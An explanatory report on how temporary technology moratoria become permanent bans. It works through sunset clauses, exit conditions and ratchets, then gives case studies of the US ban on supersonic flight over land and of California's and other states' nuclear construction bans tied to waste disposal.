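# How temporary technology moratoria harden into permanent bans

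## What a technology moratorium is and when it counts as permanent

A technology moratorium is a temporary halt on building, testing, selling or using a technology. Governments impose moratoria by law or by order, and scientists and treaty partners have sometimes agreed to them voluntarily. Usually the technology has arrived before the rules for it, and a pause gives officials time to study the risks and write them. Some moratoria end within weeks, while other restraints last for decades. The United States barred civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the rule for more than fifty years. California made new nuclear plants wait for an approved way to dispose of their waste, and Switzerland has repeatedly extended its moratorium on genetically modified crops. A moratorium hardens when it outlives its stated date, condition or reason, or turns into a ban with no end.

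The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant an imperial edict that delayed debtors' payments without cancelling their debts. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) keeps that sense, placing a moratorium between consent and prohibition. The activity stops, and it may later be fully banned, resume as before, or resume under new limits. Anyone drafting a moratorium must decide which activities it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and how it ends.

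People who propose a moratorium are often vague about its end. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, and found that the ETC Group, a campaigning organization, used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. An openly permanent ban is easier to classify. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved such a ban on data centers, the facilities that house the computers for cloud services and AI, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

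### Four ways to write the ending

In a hypothetical island republic, a company wants to release an engineered bacterium into the harbors to eat spilled oil. Nobody can recall the bacterium once it is released, so parliament halts all releases on January 1, 2030. What happens next depends on the exit condition, which is what must happen or what someone must show before the halt ends, and on the default, which is what the law will be if nobody acts.

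If the law forbids releases until January 1, 2033, it has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Without renewal, the company may open its tanks that day, and anyone who still objects has to win a new vote. In 2026, legislators proposed data center moratoria with sunset clauses in South Dakota, until June 30, 2027, and in Vermont, until 2030, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

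Now suppose the law forbids releases until the harbor agency certifies that the bacterium dies within thirty days in seawater. Releases then stay illegal by default, in 2033 and in 2063, unless the company produces the evidence and the agency signs. Parliament may have expected a year of laboratory work, but the halt would continue even if no bacterium could ever pass. The republic would then have a de facto moratorium, a halt that results from officials not deciding or from a condition nobody can meet, without any law that says "ban". Sometimes the body that imposed the halt also controls whether the condition is met. For example, a South Carolina bill in the Rockefeller Institute's list would stop local approvals until the legislature adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework".

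Parliament could also forbid releases for one year and allow itself to renew the halt each December. Like a halt with a fixed date, this one lapses if nobody acts, but how easily it lapses depends on the renewal process. If parliament must hold a separate debate, the halt can easily lapse. If the renewal is one line in a budget that has to pass, clerks copy it from last year's text, and the company's allies must get it removed. Some laws cap the renewals. California lets its cities adopt an urgent moratorium for 45 days and extend it to roughly two years in all, according to GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings.

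The loosest wording would forbid releases "until more is known" about the effect on marine life. It sets no end date or test for lifting the halt, and it doesn't specify who decides. The halt therefore continues by default. Every study leaves something unknown, so no finding obliges anyone to lift the halt, and a company's legal position is the same whether it has published ten reassuring papers or none.

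Drafters can combine a fixed end date with an end condition. In *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of local moratoria on data centers, solar and wind farms and battery storage in the United States, Bommarito (2026) advises local officials to use an "earlier of" clause, which ends the pause on a fixed date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. Under a "later of" clause, the pause would continue past that date if the rules were delayed.

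### Signs that a moratorium is hardening

Supporters of a moratorium seldom announce that they no longer see it as temporary, so an observer has to look for one of three visible changes: the moratorium outlasts its end date or condition, its defenders replace the original justification with a new one, or lawmakers move it into a stronger legal form.

Herzog and Parson describe how the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea went from a temporary moratorium to an indefinite one to a ban in ten years. In 1983 the members of the London Convention, the treaty on dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could report on the risks in 1985. The experts reached no conclusion about low-level waste. The members then extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked a new panel to study the "scientific, political, legal, economic, and social dimensions" of dumping, a much wider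 question than whether it was dangerous. After six years that panel had found no evidence of significant harm, but most governments had by then turned against dumping. In 1993 they amended the treaty to ban it, with a review every 25 years. Five countries abstained and none voted against.

Any one of these signs, such as an extension, can wrongly suggest that a moratorium is becoming permanent. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed not to drill for oil and gas near their sea border in the western Gulf of Mexico for ten years, and they later extended the moratorium to 2014. They used the time to negotiate a treaty on shared reservoirs, and the moratorium ended when that treaty took effect.

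A new reason for keeping a moratorium can be fair. The International Whaling Commission set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986 and planned to reconsider after a scientific report in 1990. The report concluded that whalers could safely take some whales from some stocks. The members declined to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to make sure that whalers kept to the limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Whaling countries saw this as a broken promise, but the demand for enforcement had some basis, because the commission had ignored its own scientists through the 1960s and set limits far too high. Either way, the original exit condition no longer determined whether the moratorium would end.

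Legal form is the easiest sign of permanence to check. A voluntary pledge may become a binding treaty, an executive order a statute, and a statute a constitutional clause. Each change usually means more people must agree to undo it.

### Why the way out can be narrower than the way in

Lawyers and political scientists call the duty to produce the evidence the burden of proof. It falls either on those who want to use a technology or on those who want to restrict it. In the island republic, the fixed date eventually puts the burden on the objectors, who must persuade parliament again, while the seawater test puts it permanently on the company.

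A veto point is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a recent example from New York. In June 2026 both houses of the state legislature passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. In July she instead issued a one-year executive order that pauses environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts. The bill needed approval from both chambers and the governor, and repealing it later would have required the same approvals, whereas a governor can issue or revoke the order alone.

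A ratchet is any mechanism that makes a restraint easier to impose or tighten than to relax. It can arise even under a fair rule. The whaling commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit in either direction. In 1982 the opponents of whaling won that majority, by 25 votes to 7, and set a zero limit that took effect in 1986. Because zero was now the default, slightly more than a quarter of the votes could keep it in place under the same rule.

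Some moratoria are lifted quickly, though. Hill County, Texas, adopted a data center moratorium in 2026 and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers. A moratorium may be very easy to lift when its legal basis is weak and its opponent is rich.

### What a pause is worth if nobody can end it

The best argument for a pause rests on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the island republic's bacterium has an even chance of bringing benefits worth 100 or doing damage worth 150. Releasing it today has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, and a permanent ban is worth zero. A pause in which scientists find out which case is true does better than either, because the republic can then release the bacterium only if it is beneficial.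 That is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, or 40 after subtracting 10 for the study and the delay.

This assumes that parliament will lift the halt after good news. Let *q* be the probability that it does. The pause is then worth 50*q* − 10. At *q* = 1 that is 40, at *q* = 0.5 it is 15, and at *q* = 0.2 it is zero. Below that, the republic would do better to ban the bacterium outright and save the cost of the study. A pause that nobody can end has no option value. A commenter under *Deconfusing Pauses*, a discussion of halting AI development on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly wrote that a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it".

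The argument also depends on the release being hard to undo. If the republic could recall the bacterium after releasing it, it could watch for problems and stop if any appeared, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

Some people who vote for a moratorium do not want the option of lifting it later. Herzog and Parson distinguish moratoria meant to manage a risk, moratoria meant to help a negotiation, and moratoria in conflicts of principle, where opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. Opponents on principle would rather have a ban, so they count it as a success if the moratorium becomes permanent. They may accept a moratorium because it is the most they can get for now, or because they expect opinion to move their way while it lasts. They also tend to need allies who care only about the risk, so supporters of the same moratorium can have opposite hopes for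 how it ends.

### Two cautions about the evidence

A law can persist without being the reason a technology is absent. The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea seems to have had little effect in the United States, Britain or Russia. The United States observed it, but had already stopped dumping in 1970, when it decided that the sea was not the cheapest place for the waste. Britain planned to keep dumping despite the moratorium until its seafarers' union refused to handle the cargo. Russia dumped hundreds of tons into the Sea of Japan in October 1993. A technology can also be absent because people wrongly believe it is banned. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), notes that nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England for centuries because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

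To judge whether a long-lived ban mattered, one has to ask who would have used the technology without it. Permit applications from before the ban are good evidence that it mattered, as is active use of the technology in similar places that never had a ban. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of cases by the research group AI Impacts, applies a version of this test by counting a case only if somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from the technology. Applying the test takes judgment because, as Maas warns, once a government has dropped a technology, people tend to conclude that it never would have worked and overlook decisions that were in fact based on risk or treaty commitments.

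The cases people remember are also a biased sample. A moratorium that lasts forty years attracts lawsuits, campaigns and the interest of historians, while one that serves its purpose and lapses leaves little record. Few people outside the oil business, for example, have heard of the drilling pause in the Gulf of Mexico. An estimate based on famous moratoria will therefore overstate how often they harden into permanent bans.

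Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of technology moratoria and how long they lasted. In 2016, Herzog and Parson called the literature "strikingly thin" and found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. They carefully chose twelve moratoria for their own study, but included only those that had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature, which leaves out less-discussed ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last changed in 2023, lists three cases the group investigated in which people resisted incentives to pursue a technology, and a larger number it did not investigate.

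The technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports about 40, most of them short-lived. His chart of durations includes only prohibitions that have ended, so it leaves out bans still in force, however old, and understates how long bans last. The durations are also uncertain. Kelly says the Japanese shoguns' ban on guns lasted a century, while Maas says it lasted 250 years.

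The nearest thing to a census is Bommarito's, which covers only local governments in one country. His website, also called *Moratorium Nation* (2026), listed 222 moratoria in April 2026: 148 in force, 24 pending or proposed, and 50 that had expired or that local governments had replaced or rescinded. These figures don't give a survival rate, because most of the moratoria had not yet had time to harden or end. Of the 213 with a recorded date, 189 began in 2025 or later, and most local moratoria run for six to twelve months. "Replaced" can also mean that strict permanent rules followed the pause. The list is also incomplete. A rural township's unpublicized 90-day pause is very likely missing, according to the dataset's page of *Known gaps and limitations*. Measuring how often moratoria harden would require following all those adopted in a given period until each one ends. Bommarito plans to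 do this for his own list, according to the dataset's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but had not done it by April 2026.

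## The United States ban on supersonic flight over land

In March 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, banned civil supersonic flight over the country, with no end date. The FAA agreed that it should review the ban as knowledge of sonic booms improved, and it allowed test flights so that manufacturers could supply that knowledge. It first proposed lifting the ban in July 2026 and appears not to have issued a final rule by the end of that October.

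### Sonic booms and the Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When it flies faster than sound, the waves pile up into shock waves, which are almost instant jumps in pressure, along its nose, wings and tail. The shock waves usually merge into two on the way down, and people on the ground hear a sonic boom, which sounds like a crack or a clap of thunder. The boom reaches the ground along the whole supersonic part of the route, across a strip that can be tens of miles wide.

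Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the British-French airliner that carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, made booms of about 2 psf. That is only about 0.1 percent of normal pressure at sea level (about 2,116 psf), but the rise is sudden enough to startle people and rattle windows.

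In 1964 the United States government was planning a supersonic airliner and wanted to know whether people would put up with the noise. From February to July, Air Force jets flew over Oklahoma City for the FAA and made eight sonic booms a day, 1,253 in all, with planned strengths of 1 to 2 pounds per square foot. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times during the tests. In the last round, 27% said they could not accept eight booms a day indefinitely.

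Nearly three-quarters of residents said they could live with the booms. But the jets flew only in the daytime, residents knew the tests would end, and many of them worked in aviation, so people elsewhere might have been less tolerant. No one had decided how many objectors would make a boom unacceptable, either. The FAA's proposal to replace the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), attributes the original prohibition to "significant public backlash" against the agency's boom tests of the 1960s and 1970s.

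### The rule of March 1973

The FAA proposed the ban in April 1970 and adopted it three years later. Nobody could fly a civil aircraft over the United States faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, without the agency's authorization. Military aircraft were exempt. The FAA published the rule in the Federal Register with a far longer explanation that answers the public's comments one by one.

The FAA put the burden of proof on the industry. It wrote that the duty to show that a new and possibly harmful activity was environmentally acceptable "rests on the proponent of such actions rather than on the potentially affected public".

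Some commenters wanted a limit on the boom instead of on speed. The FAA replied that it had no basis for setting an "acceptable" overpressure, and that pilots could read their Mach number in the cockpit but could not tell how strong their boom was on the ground. Manufacturers had asked for permission to make acceptable booms, but none had sent evidence to support a particular limit or to show that they could keep a boom below it. They also had not shown that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance.

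Other commenters asked for periodic reviews. The FAA agreed that it should review the rule and lift any restriction shown to be unnecessary, but it set no date for a review and did not say what would count as showing that a restriction was unnecessary.

One commenter warned that the demonstration might never come, because banning all booms would make the future of small supersonic aircraft too uncertain for anyone to finance them. Investors would have to pay for designs, models and prototypes "without which there could be no prospect of even starting to find out" whether the finished aircraft would be quiet enough to fly. The commenter was describing evidence starvation, in which a ban stops the research or experience needed to justify lifting it.

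The FAA did not dispute this. It answered that companies would have to weigh the risk against the market "until a truly acceptable and controllable sonic boom signature can be conservatively demonstrated". Otherwise, it argued, the people under the flight path would bear the risk instead of investors. The FAA conceded that there was no emergency, but it hoped an early rule would keep manufacturers from investing in aircraft designs on the assumption that sonic booms would one day be allowed over land.

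The FAA regarded supersonic flight as a privilege and wanted to be able to suspend an authorization immediately if the boom proved worse than expected. It refused to approve supersonic flight as part of a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, because the law made those certificates hard to revoke. This gave investors another reason to hesitate, since a manufacturer could spend years earning an authorization that the agency could suspend at any time.

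The agency did not want to end supersonic aviation. It refused several commenters' requests to forbid even test flights, calling controlled research an inescapable part of environmental improvement. Still, most of the changes between the proposed and final rules made them stricter. The agency extended the ban to territorial waters, dropped a clause that would have allowed flights "necessary for aircraft development", and required applicants to show why they could not test over the ocean. It also decided to protect the public from any boom that instruments could measure, including inaudible ones.

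An appendix to the rule avoided the question of acceptability by letting the FAA authorize supersonic flight outside the test areas if the operator showed that no measurable overpressure would reach the ground under any foreseeable conditions. In principle, an airline could have flown faster than sound over land from the first day of the ban if it made no boom there. The standard was strict because sensitive instruments can detect pressure changes far too weak to hear. By 2026 the FAA was describing its special authorizations as permits for research and testing in isolated areas.

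### Fifty years of work on airport noise

The first important change made the ban stricter. Concorde's sonic booms had been reaching the shore while the aircraft was still over the sea, so in 1978 the FAA prohibited flights to or from American airports from causing booms that reached the United States. The same rule limited takeoff and landing noise for most supersonic aircraft.

The FAA then focused mostly on airport noise, a separate obstacle from the sonic boom. The agency must set noise standards for an aircraft before it can certify the design, and the fast, narrow jets of air that suit supersonic flight are loud on the runway.

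By the FAA's account, it asked the industry in 1986 for information about engines, noise tests and costs. In 1990 it proposed to hold supersonic aircraft to the same airport noise limits as subsonic aircraft, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. On the same day it issued a policy statement that future supersonic airliners must be no noisier around airports than subsonic ones. It updated the statement in 2008. A policy statement doesn't create a certification standard, so manufacturers still had no rule to design to.

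In 2018, Congress told the FAA to lead the creation of rules for civil supersonic flight and to write the missing airport standards. The FAA proposed some standards in April 2020 but then set them aside to work on a common one through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel. An ICAO committee endorsed a standard in February 2025, but ICAO was still reviewing it when the FAA wrote its 2026 proposal. The only rule the FAA finished in this period, in January 2021, made it easier to apply for test flights.

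None of these proposals would have lifted the ban on flight over land. The FAA's history of its rule lists no proposal between 1973 and 2026 to change the speed limit. The agency had agreed in principle to review the limit, but the rule did not require it to start, so the ban continued by default.

### Supersonic flight without a loud boom

An aircraft can keep its sonic boom off the ground by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height. The lower part of a descending shock wave therefore travels faster than the upper part, which bends the wave upward. If the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground, an effect engineers call Mach cutoff.

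In still, standard air, sound travels at about 660 miles per hour at 40,000 feet and about 760 at sea level. The boom stays off the ground as long as the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at the surface, so the limit at 40,000 feet is about Mach 1.15 (760/660). This limit is lower on a cold day, and winds and high ground also change it, so the crew needs good weather data along the whole route. People on the ground can still hear a faint rumble, which NASA researchers compared to background street noise.

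Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that wants to build a supersonic airliner called Overture, flew its small demonstrator, the XB-1, in this way on February 10, 2025. The flight required special authorization from the FAA. NASA had demonstrated the technique in an earlier research project. According to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate*, members of Congress wrote their bills to end the ban in direct response to Boom's flights.

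Mach cutoff gives up most of the speed advantage that made Concorde attractive. At 760 miles per hour, an aircraft is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner, while Concorde was more than twice as fast. When the House debated its bill, Representative Taylor of Ohio spoke of flying "DC to Los Angeles in just 2 hours" (Congressional Record, 2026). That trip is about 2,300 miles, so the aircraft would have to average 1,150 miles per hour, or roughly Mach 1.7. At that speed, its sonic boom would reach the ground across the country, which the bill he was supporting would not allow.

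Going faster over land without a loud boom requires a different aircraft. In low-boom shaping, designers give the aircraft a long, thin nose and arrange its wings, engine and tail so that the shock waves stay separate on their way down. People on the ground should then hear a soft thump instead of a crack. NASA built the X-59 to test the idea. It first flew on October 28, 2025, and has since reached Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet in over 40 flights, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). Its first supersonic flight was on June 5, 2026 (NASA, 2026).

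The X-59's team still has to measure whether its boom is as quiet as the designers intended before NASA can fly it over towns and survey residents, as interviewers did in Oklahoma City. It is therefore still unknown how much boom people will accept, a question the FAA could not answer in 1973.

### The proposal of July 2026

In June 2025, President Trump directed the FAA by executive order to repeal the ban by December 3 of that year. The FAA published its proposal on July 2, 2026, seven months after that deadline, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

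The FAA proposes to let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the overpressure at the surface is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. An operator would first have to show the agency, by measurement or modeling, that it could stay within the limit, and then follow any conditions the agency set. It would not need approval for each flight or route, and the FAA's finding would stay valid as long as the operator met the criteria, so the finding would be a much better basis for investment than a permit for test flights.

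The FAA based the figure of 0.11 psf on two sets of measurements. NASA had recorded the rumble that remains when Mach cutoff succeeds. A government research center in Massachusetts had measured Concorde's secondary booms, weak pressure waves that reach the ground after bending or bouncing through the upper atmosphere. The center recorded the booms in New England, matched them to flights using airline schedules and radar tracks, and published its study in 1980. The FAA chose a level at which only the rumble and secondary booms too weak to hear remain.

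The FAA says, much as it did in 1973, that it lacks the data to set a tolerable level of boom, so it has set the new limit at a level where people would hear no boom at all. This resembles the exception in the 1973 appendix, except that operators would have a number to meet, whereas the old rule prohibited any measurable boom. The FAA still faces the obstacle it described in 1973, but manufacturers have shown that they can avoid it by flying at lower speeds, and a president has ordered the agency to act.

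Low-boom flight would remain illegal over land whenever the overpressure exceeded 0.11 psf. If the X-59 works as planned but its thump exceeds that level, an airliner with the same shaping would still need a test authorization. ICAO does not expect to finish an international standard for low-boom flight until 2031. The executive order gives the FAA until June 2027 to write a final standard. That standard is supposed to account for what communities will accept, but the X-59 may not have produced that evidence by then.

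The proposal also leaves takeoff and landing noise to a later rule. The FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for a type certificate based on this proposal alone. If one did, the agency would have to write airport noise limits for that aircraft.

The public had until August 17, 2026, to comment. Lawyers reported in National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) that environmental and noise groups were already signaling opposition. Such groups could cite the FAA's own text, in which the agency acknowledges that operators must allow for uncertainty about the weather. A wrong forecast could send a full boom to the ground. The agency also says it may later need to regulate the rumble.

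Congress may make the change harder to reverse by writing it into a statute, because repealing a statute can be blocked at more stages than changing an FAA rule. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act on March 24, 2026, without a recorded vote. The bill would give the FAA one year to allow supersonic flight "in such a manner that no sonic boom reaches the ground", and it would require final airport noise standards by April 1, 2027. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version by voice vote in July, with a substitute text from Senator Ted Budd, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by the end of October. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

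### Whether the ban stopped supersonic travel

Many of the ban's critics believe that Americans would be flying at supersonic speed today without it. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond made this case in *Make America Boom Again* (2016), a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. They blamed the ban for the stagnation of supersonic flight and proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder, told AviationPros that the ban "has held back progress for more than half a century".

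Supersonic airliners lost important American support before the FAA adopted the ban in March 1973. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in March 1971. The government had been covering most of the development cost, and Boeing did not continue with its own money. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. The ban may still have influenced these decisions, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and everyone involved could expect it.

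Concorde was also expensive to run. It had about 100 seats and burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with four times as many passengers. Oil prices rose steeply within a year of the ban. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, whose governments had paid to develop the aircraft. The American ban did not apply over the ocean, yet no other Western manufacturer built a supersonic airliner for transoceanic routes.

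Fuel use is also a large part of the environmental case against supersonic travel today. In *Environmental Performance of Emerging Commercial Supersonic Aircraft* (2018), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the new designs would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary airliners. That would raise fares as well as emissions. Boom's supporters answer that its aircraft will be able to run entirely on lower-emission fuels, but those fuels are scarce and cost more.

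The airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, just below the speed of sound because of the ban, and gave up the route for lack of passengers. The ban hurt the service by taking away the only reason to choose Concorde. The Soviet Union had no such ban, and its Tu-144 carried passengers at supersonic speed between Moscow and Alma-Ata on 55 flights over seven months. The Tu-144 was unreliable, though, and a service in a planned economy is little evidence of what travelers would have paid for.

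Dourado and Hammond's argument is more convincing for aircraft that nobody built. A small jet makes a weaker boom than an airliner, and people who charter or own business jets already pay a great deal to save time. Many of their trips are over land, where the ban removed the advantage of a faster jet. The 1973 commenter was worried about this kind of aircraft. Aerion, an American company, spent years designing a supersonic business jet that would have used Mach cutoff over land, but closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money to build the jet. The ban may have deterred investors, but so may the cost of developing an aircraft and engine for an untested market.

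Boom has shown that a company can raise money while the ban is in force. It built and flew the XB-1, and it finished a factory in North Carolina in June 2024. But AviationPros reports that Boom has hired few people there because it is still working on the engine. The ban probably had a small effect on the airliners of the 1970s and a larger one on the smaller aircraft that might have followed, but nobody has measured either effect. In its 2026 proposal, the FAA quantified only the paperwork savings for itself and the industry, about $2.4 million.

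## Nuclear construction bans that wait for a waste repository

In 1976 California stopped permitting new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The moratorium had no end date, unlike Switzerland's ten-year nuclear moratorium of 1990. It was still in force in October 2026, because no federal agency had given that approval. At least fifteen other states adopted restrictions, many with a similar condition. Six of those states have since lifted theirs without waiting for a solution to the waste problem.

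### What California's law requires

Nuclear reactor operators must periodically replace the uranium fuel rods. The spent fuel is intensely radioactive and remains so for thousands of years. Plants kept it on site in pools of water. Designers had made the pools small because they expected plants to send the fuel away for reprocessing, which chemically recovers usable material. Reprocessing did not develop as expected, and the pools began to fill.

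In 1976 California legislators passed a package of bills as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, an initiative to restrict nuclear power. Voters rejected the initiative, but the bills became law. The job of deciding whether the new waste condition had been met went to the California Energy Commission, which the state had created two years earlier to certify power plants.

The main provision, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), exempts four reactors at the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre plants. For any other reactor, a federal agency must first approve a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste, which includes spent fuel. The Energy Commission must then find that the technology exists and has this approval, report the finding to the legislature, and wait 100 legislative days. During that time either house can reject the finding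 by majority vote. If one does, the commission must reexamine the finding. If it reaches the same conclusion, the legislature can block it only by passing a statute through both houses.

The last stage favors nuclear companies, because the commission may start certifying plants if the legislature does nothing. But neither a company nor the state can complete the first stage. In the island republic described earlier, the company could test its bacterium in seawater and bring the results to the agency. Even if a California utility invented a perfect disposal method, it would still need federal approval.

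Federal approval of a demonstrated disposal method would satisfy the law, even without a working repository (a permanent underground store for the waste). A companion provision makes plants that need reprocessing wait until the federal government approves a reprocessing technology.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which put nuclear safety under federal control, overrode California's law. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the state.

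In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, while states may decide whether they need more power plants and which kinds are worth the money. A state could not ban reactors on the grounds that they were unsafe, so the outcome depended on why California had acted.

California said its reasons were economic. Without a way to dispose of spent fuel, reactors could fill their storage pools and have to shut down, or face unpredictable storage costs. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the legislative committee behind the bills had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The utilities replied that Proposition 15 and some companion laws were more plainly about safety. The Court declined to look for the state's true motive and accepted its economic rationale.

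The utilities also pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, was still licensing reactors. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the NRC to stop licensing them until it determined that a method of permanent disposal existed. The NRC refused this request, which was close to California's condition. The Court answered that an NRC license means a plant is safe to build, and that a state may still consider it a bad investment.

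Congress nearly settled the matter while the California case was under way. In 1982 the Senate adopted Senator James McClure's amendment to the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The amendment declared that the Act satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology, which might have met California's condition before anyone had chosen a repository site. A House committee left the language out after witnesses urged it not to affect the case, and the final law followed the House version.

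The ruling gave every state with such a law a reason to defend it on grounds of cost, whatever worried its voters. This makes it harder to tell what evidence would persuade a legislature to let reactors return.

### How the repository failed

The 1982 Act set up a program to build a deep repository, and the federal government was supposed to begin taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, and in 2002 it approved the site over the objection of Nevada's governor. The Department of Energy applied to the NRC for a construction license in 2008. Two years later, under President Obama, the department tried to withdraw the application, and in 2011 Congress stopped the funding.

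*Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, attributes the loss of funding to Nevada's continued opposition. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of *AB 2647* (2026) also lists technical and legal problems, poor quality assurance, licensing delays and rising costs.

After a court ordered the NRC to spend the money it had left for the license review, its staff finished evaluating the Yucca Mountain site in January 2015. They found that the design met most requirements, including those for long-term safety, but that the Department of Energy lacked the necessary land and water rights. The NRC never decided whether to grant the license.

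This made California's condition about technology depend on a dispute over a site, because the NRC licenses particular repositories. The NRC had concluded in 1984 that deep disposal was technically feasible, but California's law requires a demonstrated method. According to the Senate committee, neither the NRC nor the Energy Commission has ever found that such a method exists. Nucleation Capital, an investment firm, has petitioned the state to declare the condition satisfied anyway.

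The danger California cited for its ban has since shrunk. Utilities packed their spent fuel pools more tightly and later moved older fuel into dry casks of steel and concrete, so full pools did not force the shutdowns people had feared. The federal government has paid utilities billions of dollars in damages for failing to collect the fuel. But the waste is still at the plants, including some that closed long ago, and nobody knows its final cost.

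### A federal halt that ended in two years

The NRC later had to stop issuing licenses too, because there was still no repository. Since 1979 it had been reviewing whether it could properly license reactors before anyone had a way to dispose of their waste. Its answer was the "waste confidence" rule, which relied on the expectation that a repository would open in time. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the latest version of the rule. The court held that the NRC had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened, and had not adequately studied leaks and fires in the storage pools.

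In August the NRC stopped issuing final licenses that relied on the rule, both for new reactors and for extending the lives of old ones, but it kept reviewing applications. To lift the halt, it had to produce an environmental study that would withstand a court challenge, and it gave its staff 24 months to do so. The study considered storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for 100 years beyond that, and indefinitely. In August 2014 the NRC adopted a new rule based on the study and resumed licensing. The appeals court upheld the rule in 2016.

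The country was no closer to a repository in 2014 than in 2012, but the NRC could end its halt because it controlled the work that the exit condition required. California had made the end of its halt depend on Congress, two federal agencies and, in practice, the government of Nevada, none of which had any duty to California to complete a repository.

An agency that sets the condition for ending its own moratorium may be tempted to make that condition easy to meet. States and environmental groups challenged the new rule in court again, objecting among other things that the NRC had assumed people would keep looking after the waste indefinitely. The judges could reject the study, so the NRC could not lift the halt simply by declaring itself satisfied.

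### What other states required

Most of the other states that restricted nuclear construction also set a condition about waste, but the conditions varied in strictness. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006) compared the statutes for a committee of Wisconsin legislators. California, Connecticut, Illinois and Kentucky required only an approved technology for waste disposal. Oregon required a licensed repository, and West Virginia required one that had been running for 24 months. Wisconsin would have accepted a facility in another country. Montana required a finding that radioactive material had no reasonable chance of escaping from any cause, including acts of God, a standard that perhaps no facility could meet.

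| State | Adopted | What a new plant needed | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Approval by the legislature | In force |
| New Jersey | 1970s | A safe disposal method that met NRC standards | Replaced in April 2026 by a storage requirement |
| California | 1976 | A federally approved disposal technology | In force; study due by January 2028 |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two-thirds of each house of the legislature | In force |
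| Montana | 1978 | Findings on waste, safety and liability; approval by voters | Repealed in 2021 |
| Oregon | 1980 | A licensed repository; approval by voters | In force |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | An operating disposal facility and other findings; approval by voters | In force; repeal bill under consideration |
| Wisconsin | Early 1980s | A facility with room for the state's waste; an economic advantage for customers | Repealed in 2016 |
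| Kentucky | 1984 | A federally approved disposal technology | Repealed in 2017 |
| New York | 1986 | No route: Long Island's public power authority may not build one in its area | In force on Long Island only |
| Illinois | 1987 | A federally approved disposal technology, or a statute approving the plant | Relaxed in 2023, repealed in January 2026 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | No route: outright ban | In force |
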